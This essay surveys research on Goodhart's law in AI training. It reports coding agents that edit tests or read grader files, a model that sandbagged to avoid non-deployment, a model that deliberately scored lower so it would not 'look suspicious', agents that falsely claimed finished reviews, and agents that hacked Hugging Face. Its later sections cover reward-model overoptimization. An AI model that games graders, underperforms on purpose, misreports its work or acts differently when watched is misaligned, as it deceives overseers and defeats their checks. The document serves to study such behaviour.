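Reinforcement learning on test results fits the cobra formula closely. A common form of it rewards the model for its score M and charges it a price β for each nat of KL divergence from the original model. If P(y) is the original probability of an output y, the distribution Q that does best under this objective satisfies

ln Q(y) = ln P(y) + M(y)/β − a constant.

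If one treats a model's log-probabilities as its preferences among outputs, the new preferences are the old ones plus the metric, weighted by 1/β.

Suppose M is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the probability of each passing output, relative to the failing ones, by e⁵, or about 148. A model that passed 1% of the time before training will pass about 60% of the time afterward. If a tenth of its original passes came from editing the tests, such passes will rise from 0.1% of all its outputs to about 6%. The metric scores a passing edit and an honest repair the same, so training makes both more common by the same factor.

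Actual training does not reach this optimum exactly, and Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their runs. More importantly, a preference in this statistical sense may not be a goal. Training makes passing outputs more common without necessarily making the model aim to pass. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model can reliably act in ways that earn a high reward without representing reward internally.

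An agent that edits a test file is manipulating the metric, which is causal Goodhart regardless of why it made the edit. The origin is a cobra effect if the agent made the edit because training had rewarded passing tests, and adversarial misalignment if it did so to get a back door deployed. The edit looks the same in either case, so any evidence of its origin has to come from how the agent behaves when its circumstances change.

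### What has changed since 2022

Gao and colleagues defined adversarial Goodhart as a model actively manipulating the proxy, and in 2022 they judged their models too weak to do this. They warned that their smooth trends might break down once models became capable of it, and suggested studying this in future research. Their models were versions of GPT-3 that wrote a single answer to a prompt, so they could exploit the reward model only by writing answers that it overrated.

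Coding agents can manipulate the proxy directly, because they have tools and sometimes share a computer with the grader. By the 2022 definition, every agent that has deleted a failing test to get a pass has shown adversarial Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter definition of adversarial misalignment requires the agent to have a different goal from the developer's and to anticipate how the developer will choose.

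Models have also begun to reason about how people will judge their work. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed the model o3 through part of its training, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. Metagaming became more common on tests of both ability and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). On the alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training had included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, because on one test metagaming rose while reasoning length hardly changed.

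Some of this reasoning was about graders. On a coding task with no solution, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. It also searched more often for a grader it assumed existed.

Successful reward hacking in the training tasks remained very rare while thinking about graders increased. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran part of a test suite that other researchers had designed to detect broader misalignment after reward hacking, and found none.

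### Habit or a model of the grader

An agent's cheating may be a learned habit that training rewarded and that now occurs whenever a task looks familiar. Gui interprets the searches for nonexistent fixes this way. Alternatively, the agent may have some idea of who judges its work and what they reward, and cheat when this makes cheating seem worthwhile.

The two readings make different predictions when the model's beliefs about its grader change but the task stays the same. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed those beliefs by further training two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the roles were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

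The researchers used documents instead of a line in the prompt because the invented preferences were often implausible, so a model might not have believed such a line. It might also have taken the line for a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preferences because graders would reward that.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
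|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, whereas a fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means would have produced similar rates in both columns. In coding tests with invented style preferences, the grader's influence grew over training while that of other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more suggestible. Neither version had received safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

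Højmark and colleagues used the same method to compare the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Reversing the documents shifted the original model's behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. Training on particular cheats therefore seems to have taught the model to follow graders more generally, since separate habits would not explain the larger shift. But the original model also shifted substantially, though nobody had deliberately trained it to cheat.

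In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports a related sensitivity in Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. In a honeypot environment, a test task with a planted opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

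The drop is hard to explain as pure habit, but the added sentence may have suggested that someone was watching, or it may have clarified what the evaluator cared about, as the definition of "ability" did in Hoang's chess experiment. Testing a request for honest work that doesn't mention measurement would help separate these explanations. The comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

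Recognizing a test can also lead a model to exploit it more. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognized a web-research benchmark and used that knowledge to decrypt its answers. Fable 5.2, by contrast, cheated less when told about the test.

Warnings are weaker evidence because an obedient model would respond to them too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking puzzles under three prompts. With the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. The models may have adapted to the rules, or this may be what was left after they dropped the most clearly forbidden method. Four models cheated more after a warning, but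 the study ran each combination of model, task and prompt only once (1,518 runs in total), so small increases could be chance.

A simpler approach is to read the model's reasoning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a user claims to be one of the model's graders, and a second model reads the first model's private reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to answer, or suspects a test. These are worth separating because a model may mention a grader that has no effect on its choice. A model can also act on the grader without mentioning it. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

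Both readings can apply to the same agent. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may rely on rules of thumb in ordinary conversation and reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training. A search for a missing fix is limited evidence of habit, since an agent with mistaken beliefs about the evaluation would search too. In Gui's experiment, the DeepSeek model that guessed it was in a benchmark before searching the disk may have been such a case.

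### An aim beyond the score

An agent can model its grader without being an opponent in the strong sense. Højmark and colleagues distinguish an agent that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect something else, such as its freedom from being modified. The first fits the cobra effect, the weak form of adversarial Goodhart, while the second fits adversarial misalignment, the strong form, in which the agent deliberately misleads the developer's selection. Both agents do what they believe the grader rewards while one is present, so the experiment with the invented documents cannot distinguish them.

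The clearest sign of a further purpose would be an agent that gives up score to get something else. The three explanations then lead to different expectations:

| Observation | Habit | Wants the score | Has a further aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats where cheating cannot pay | Yes | Only by mistake | Only by mistake |
| Changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change | No | Yes | Yes, while the grader's verdict matters to its aim |
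| Gives up score for something else | No | No | Yes |

A hack that OpenAI agents carried out in 2026 shows how much the classification depends on motive. The agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Coordination on this scale is hard to explain as habit alone, but by itself it fits either of the other two columns. The hack was a cobra effect if the agents wanted a better score, and closer to adversarial misalignment if they wanted something else.

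There is little evidence of agents giving up score. In one of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model learns that a score above a certain threshold will prevent its deployment. The released version of o3 underperformed on purpose in 10.8% of runs, compared with 1.7% for a late version before alignment training. OpenAI thinks the released model was at least partly motivated by the consequences for deployment or for its abilities.

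This resembles adversarial misalignment, because the model chose its answers with the developer's later decision in mind. But the scenario was artificial and supplied the motive. A model that sought only reward might also underperform if it guessed that the real, unstated grader rewarded underperformance. Such a guess is plausible, because o3 considered a growing range of theories about what the environment rewarded in such tests.

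A case from Anthropic involved more obvious deception. Højmark and colleagues cite the company's published safety report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was trying to mislead whoever judged the work, but the case does not show that it had an aim beyond the score. It may have given up some of the score only to protect the rest, since a reviewer who discovered the leak would have thrown the result out.

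The strong form also requires the agent to foresee what the developer's selection will do. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports such foresight in tasks that did not mention training or future models. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action taken now might be reinforced and become more likely in later models, and took this into account when deciding how to act. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during training.

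GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared. If it was right, there is no Goodhart effect, however cleverly it anticipates its training, because its goals match theirs. Højmark and Newman worry that the same reasoning would also let a model preserve goals its developers did not want.

Researchers can produce the complete pattern by supplying the goal themselves. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind paper, planted conflicting goals in prompts and project files, then gave agents chances to pursue them secretly in real software projects. Even arbitrary goals, such as promoting mechanical pencils, led to substantial scheming. Agents usually schemed less when they recognized the test, though some still schemed. This suggests that current models would not need much more ability to act as opponents if they acquired such a goal, but it is not evidence that they have one.

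### Misleading a developer without meaning to

A developer's selection can go wrong in the way Campbell's law describes even if no agent intends it. Suppose a developer compares two models by how often they cheat in honeypots. Model A cheats in 20% of tasks, tested or not. Model B cheats in 34% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and in 7% when it does, like Fable 5.2 with and without the extra sentence. If B recognizes 60% of the honeypots, it will cheat in about 18% of all honeypots and look slightly more honest than A, even though it will cheat much more than A in ordinary work.

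In this example, X is the ability to recognize a test. A developer who keeps choosing the model that cheats least on honeypots will select for that ability along with honesty. Fable 5.2's results give some reason to worry about this. It cheated far less than other models on most of the honeypots peralice used, but it exploited an unintended flaw in an ordinary benchmark task. It lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did.

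There are few measurements of how much such awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, on transcripts from its safety audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But, as cheema objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company said little about how, or how much, the choices changed. The audit would be too optimistic if the model behaved better when it recognized a test, but perhaps not if it only became more cautious about pointless tasks.

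Misleading reports are another way for an agent to influence a developer's choice without any long-term aim. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which 12 agents reviewed collections of code or text. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four fifths of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. In runs with such claims, the agent missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where it opened every file. A developer who judges reviews by the final report would therefore favour some of the worst ones.

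An agent could make such claims out of habit, because reports that sounded complete earned more reward in training. Some other cases are harder to explain as carelessness. In the sessions Zhang examined, agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly did so. They knowingly disobeyed the rule, but nothing in the act suggests an aim beyond finishing the task.

Training against the visible signs may make these questions harder to answer. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, alignment training and the other steps before o3's release reduced metagaming from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

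## Whether cheating rates rise with optimization pressure

If a failure needs strong optimization, agents should show it more often as optimization pressure rises. The ideal test would increase the pressure on one model by known amounts and measure how often it cheats after each increase. Published studies only approximate this. Some compare a model that had extensive reinforcement learning with a closely related model that had less, and others let the same model reason for longer.

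### Exploits on solvable tasks

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark gives agents tasks that they can solve honestly or by taking a shortcut. (In *ImpossibleBench*, agents can pass only by cheating.) The tasks come in four families: building a data pipeline, searching server logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing lost records. In one log task, the honest route is to search a 50-megabyte file for certain identifiers, which takes about eight commands. In one run, o3 instead listed the folder's contents, found an index file meant for the grader, and copied the answers in two commands.

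Thaman scored each run in two ways. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputed the correct result on hidden data, and fixed rules searched the log of the agent's actions for exploits. A run could therefore be both correct and exploitative. Each task also had a hard variant, which required two to ten times as much honest work but offered the same shortcuts. The table shows seven of the thirteen models.

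| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, so ability alone does not explain why one never used an exploit on the standard tasks while the other did in about one case in eight.

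### The DeepSeek comparison

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero comes closest to testing the effect of optimization pressure, because the two models share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 23 times V3's. The gap was between 11.7 and 15.1 percentage points in each of the four task families, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

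The comparison is still thin evidence about optimization pressure. Thaman cautions that the models differ in everything DeepSeek did after the initial training, not only in reinforcement learning. Neither model was trained from the other, and the benchmark did not include the base model they share. The difference may arise because reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to cheat or because the example answers taught V3 not to. Comparing two models also cannot show whether cheating rises steadily with pressure or jumps at some point. The size of the difference also depends on the tasks, since R1-Zero's rate was less than six times V3's on the hard variants.

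Thaman found the same trend at three other developers. At OpenAI, cheating rates ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. But Thaman had to sort the models by how much reinforcement learning had shaped them, which outsiders cannot measure. At Anthropic, Thaman put Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the high-pressure side, but it is older than Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic may have become better at preventing exploits between the two releases.

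### More model pairs and longer reasoning

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models. The second model in each pair had received additional reasoning training that included reinforcement learning. The paper used eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In a sales setting, an agent short of its quota could reach it only by logging invalid sales. In a data-entry setting, a file that should have contained a task was empty, and the agent could get full marks by making up an answer.

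The further-trained model exploited its instructions more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. One would expect this difference if the training had rewarded coding exploits, and Anthropic has said that such rewards partly explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cases tests. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not inspect the training. They also note that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress to cheat, so part of the increase reflects greater ability.

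The smallest increase came from a pair of OLMo models. The earlier one had already been trained to imitate reasoning from two models trained with reinforcement learning, and it may have picked up some of their behavior. Imitation alone can spread cheating. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning on examples of mild reward hacking raised successful hacking on tasks involving serious harm from 28% to 78%.

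Longer reasoning resembles a longer search within a task, so it might count as added optimization pressure. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models a reasoning budget of either 2,480 or 16,000 tokens, and used the built-in low and high effort levels for three other models. All six cheated more overall with more reasoning, but the margins of error overlapped for three, and each model cheated less in at least one test setting. With no reasoning, the Claude models cheated at least as much as with the high budget. More reasoning may help a model find an exploit or lead it to reconsider one, so reasoning effort is a poor measure of pressure on the proxy.

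### Large changes without training or selection

Cheating rates can also change a lot while a model's weights stay fixed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on *ImpossibleBench* puzzles in which one visible test was wrong. They were instructed not to special-case the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

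When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the record would mark their code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but didn't receive the sentence.

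Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work. The rates differ by a factor of about 23, as they did between the two DeepSeek models, but here there was no further training.

For the live teams, the record is itself partly a form of optimization, because its labels mark passing code for the next round to copy. But in several other experiments, Vaid planted the record, so the agents saw one fixed example and nothing selected among their attempts. In one of these, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% did so when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

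Vaid proposes two explanations. The label may work as permission to cheat, and the record also shows the agent how to pass a test that every correct program fails. The label's effect supports the first. Knowing the method also seems to matter, because 34% of agents cheated even though an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats they saw.

Not every model showed this effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also depended on the problem. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled "accepted", cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

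Researchers sometimes use "pressure" to mean something other than optimization pressure. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an earlier study by Ozer and Nti in which the only kind of pressure that raised cheating was telling the agent that it had already failed several times. An agent may well cheat more after such a message, but the message isn't optimization pressure because it doesn't select among the agent's outputs or reward the agent for passing.

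### Strong models that rarely cheat

The strongest models don't appear to cheat the most in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which suggests that capability is not a good stand-in for optimization pressure. The tracker is a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

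| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the strongest public models and have some of the lowest cheating rates. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the ranking among the models with the lowest rates means little. But the margins are far too small to explain the gap between those models and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

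A low rate on one test does not always carry over to another. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the OpenAI model set a record for cheating in METR's tests. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This does not conflict with the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a later release and was given a different kind of test. The two results do show that newer OpenAI models have not cheated less on every measure.

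Which company's models cheat more can also differ between studies. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Opus 5.5 never cheated. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

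Developers train models to pass tests, which can reinforce cheating, but they may also train them not to cheat. A published cheating rate reflects both, so a heavily optimized model may have a low rate because its developer worked hard to suppress the exploits it knew about. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but developers can still train models against similar exploits.

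Models may also cheat less when they recognize a test. In one honeypot environment, Fable 5.2 cheated less when a sentence in the prompt called the environment a benchmark. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw models mention that they might be in an evaluation. They treat this rate as a lower bound on how often models recognized a test, because they could read only part of most models' reasoning and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

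Harder tasks can raise or lower the cheating rate. In *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, three models playing tic-tac-toe and chess cheated less when they had a workable alternative, and Gui found that agents searched for existing fixes mostly on harder tasks. A strong model can therefore look more honest than it is, because it gets stuck less often. Suppose one model solves 90% of tasks honestly and cheats on half of the rest, while another solves 40% honestly and cheats on a fifth of the rest. The first cheats on 5% of all tasks and the second on 12%, although the first is more likely to cheat when it gets stuck. But a harder task can also make the exploit harder to find, which lowers the cheating rate for weak models.

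The benchmarks also count different things as cheating. Thaman's rules flag an agent for reading the grader's private files, even if its answer is correct. Vaid counted only agents that passed the faulty test by forbidden means. Gray Swan's definition includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In an example from Faisal, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is a serious failure but quite different from tampering with a grader.

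The detection method matters less when the cheating is clear. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests, language-model judges and a check for edited test files. The judges detected unambiguous reward hacking very well, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

The same runs can produce very different cheating rates, depending on whether the rate is a share of passes or of all runs. In Kouremetis's baseline runs on hacking puzzles, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Because the models passed only 41.5% of the time on average, passes obtained by cheating made up about 15% of all runs. NIST, by contrast, identified only four cases in its Cybench logs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which an agent solved a puzzle with an answer it had found online.

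How evaluators treat cheating can also change their estimates of a model's ability. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can handle was either 11 or 270 hours of human work, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

### What the rates imply for each variant

A cheating rate is a symptom, and by Ulurmak and Kurban's standard a symptom alone cannot identify a Goodhart variant. However, cheating rates are more informative about some variants than others.

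The rates are most useful for the causal variant, because many of the exploits in these tests involve tampering with a grader or writing code for a specific test. The best evidence is an experiment in which Thaman changed the environment but not the models. Protecting the grader's files, limiting what agents could read, and checking each step more strictly cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks solved hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Because the models' training stayed the same, the drop supports the view that causal Goodhart depends on access. Vaid found that information and apparent permission also affect how often agents use that access. Reinforcement learning probably does too, but nothing in these experiments suggests that causal Goodhart needs a minimum amount of it.

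Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts can still make a rare exploit common. The two Claude models with no recorded exploits on Thaman's standard tasks could have true rates of up to about 1.3%, given the number of runs. If the rate were 1% and exploits outscored every honest solution, best-of-100 sampling would select an exploit about 63% of the time.

A cheating rate alone does not identify the adversarial variant, because it does not measure the agents' goals. An agent that copies an accepted cheat may simply have concluded that the team allows it.

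Regressional Goodhart does not appear in these rates at all, because it can occur without any cheating.

A rise in cheating with optimization pressure would matter most for extremal Goodhart, but even a sudden jump would not be enough to show this variant. Thaman gave agents chains of tasks and found that exploit rates were low for one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, and increased sharply at five. Part of the rise would occur even if agents cheated at the same rate on every task, because each chain counts as one observation. An agent that cheats on 1.7% of tasks would cheat at least once in about 8% of five-task chains. Thaman attributes the sharp increase to the fifth task, which was the first to depend on a hidden check that the agent could not run itself. The jump therefore seems to come from how the tasks were built, and it occurred without any additional training or selection.

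To show extremal Goodhart, researchers would need to optimize the same model by increasing amounts, measure both the proxy and the goal at each step, and find a point beyond which higher proxy scores came with worse results on the goal.

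## Extremal Goodhart: the theory and the evidence from reward models

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on language models, using reward models as the proxies, and often found that the goal rose and then fell. Extremal Goodhart would produce this curve, but so would some other mechanisms.

### Two ways to fail at the extremes

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In model insufficiency, someone learns a relationship between proxy and goal that is roughly right in the range they observed, and selection then pushes outcomes outside it. The true relationship may be the same everywhere, but the observed range was too narrow to show its shape.

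Suppose an answer of x sentences has a quality of x − x²/100, and people have only rated answers of up to ten sentences. In that range, quality rises almost linearly from 0 to 9, so length looks like a good proxy for quality. But quality peaks at 25 for an answer of 50 sentences and falls to 0 at 100 sentences. Gao and colleagues also use answer length to illustrate the extremal variant. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

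In a change of regime, the relationship between the proxy and the goal is different at the extremes, so knowing it perfectly in the ordinary range does not help. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's wind examples, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for, so the highest readings come with more damage than the usual trend would imply. In another, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects the wind. Someone who learned the relationship at low altitude and then chose the highest possible site would be relying on a rule that does not hold there.

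A more flexible model can sometimes correct the first problem using the data already in hand. The second requires data from beyond the boundary.

### How far away the boundary is

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a mathematical example in which proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution, but only points inside a circle are possible. Suppose both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the circle has a radius of 5. Without the circle, the average goal would always be 0.8 times the proxy value. With it, the only possible point at a proxy value of 5 has a goal of 0, which is no better than the average random draw.

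| Proxy value | Average goal at that value | Draws needed to expect one this high | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 44 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 800 | 6.7 |
| 3.65 | 2.7 | 14,000 | 9.6 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 130 million | 18.7 |
| 4.9 | 0.9 | 40 trillion | 31 |

The last column is the KL divergence from keeping only the points with at least that proxy value. The average goal peaks at a proxy value of about 3.65. The line 0.8 × M first meets the circle at M = 3.9, but the circle starts to exclude the best points before that.

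The circle removes only about 1 in 5,000 of the original points, so a developer who examined a thousand outcomes would probably see no sign of it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency* that "typical" outputs avoid extremal Goodhart.

The amount of optimization needed to leave the typical range depends on where the boundary lies. If the radius is 3 instead of 5, the line meets the circle at about M = 2.34, which takes about 500 draws to reach. Even then, the loss is gradual, and a developer who slightly overshoots the peak still gets a much better outcome than a random one.

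### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues made the founding measurement in 2022. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons of paired answers. They then optimized models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

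The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

R = d(a − b·d),

where R is the gain over the original model and a and b are constants for a given proxy. The first term, a·d, is the benefit of optimizing, and the second, b·d², is a loss that grows faster. The gain is largest at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b, and it returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 attempts. The whole gain would be gone at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion attempts.

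For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R = d(a − b·ln d), with different constants. This curve falls more slowly after its peak and reaches zero only at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. It cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000.

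They also interpreted the formula in terms of the four variants. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, but more steeply than a·d, and they interpreted this difference in slope as regressional Goodhart. They attributed the b term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization shifts a model's answers away from those the reward model was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which they took to mean that those proxies were more robust.

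On this reading, fresh training data should reduce the loss. If developers retrain the reward model k times during optimization, the formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gain of b·d·ln k, provided the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Going from one to two rounds would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization, with diminishing returns. It reports similar declines for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model.

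### Newer models and judges

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the goal, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions and applied best-of-n selection to as many as all 8,192, which is about 8 nats of optimization.

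As the preference data increased from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the highest achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well.

Their theory also suggests that developers should let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more. Stopping much earlier gives up real improvement, and going much further risks overoptimization. The threshold therefore depends on the amount of comparison data as well as on the task.

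In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models used as judges. A model wrote two stories for the same prompt, a judge picked the better one, and training made the model more likely to write stories like the winner. The goal was the verdict of a larger judge trained to predict which stories Reddit users had voted for. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first.

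A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a reasoning judge of the same size reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. (Elo turns wins in pairwise comparisons into a score.) A model trained with a judge that had no special training ended slightly higher, at 542. Across eight matched pairs of runs, models trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points from their peak to the end of the run, compared with 60 for the others.

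The reasoning judges were more accurate on stories written by people, yet they produced the lower peak in seven of the eight pairs. Similarly, one version of a judge that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time trained a better writer than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. In both cases, the proxy that was better in the ordinary range was worse to optimize, much as one would expect under extremal Goodhart. However, Raychev and colleagues did not identify the cause, and the two kinds of judge also differed in their training.

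More optimization sometimes helped. When the researchers loosened the constraint that keeps a model close to its starting point, the gold rating generally improved over the whole range they tried.

The gold judge is itself a learned model, so its ratings may not match what people want. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a model began with the same line. The gold judge rated these stories highly, but a person reading several of them might not like them. When a different judge compared stories from the two groups of models, it chose the story from the model trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method, which measures the gap between two reward models but not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

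### Whether a falling curve has to be extremal

Gao and colleagues inferred extremal Goodhart partly by elimination, because normally distributed errors independent of the goal could not have made performance on the goal fall. They expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause, but did not test the alternative explanation that the errors followed a different distribution.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a proxy equal to the goal plus an independent error, and varied how often very large errors occur. If the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors rare but not vanishingly rare, the goal first rises and then falls sharply as the proxy is optimized harder.

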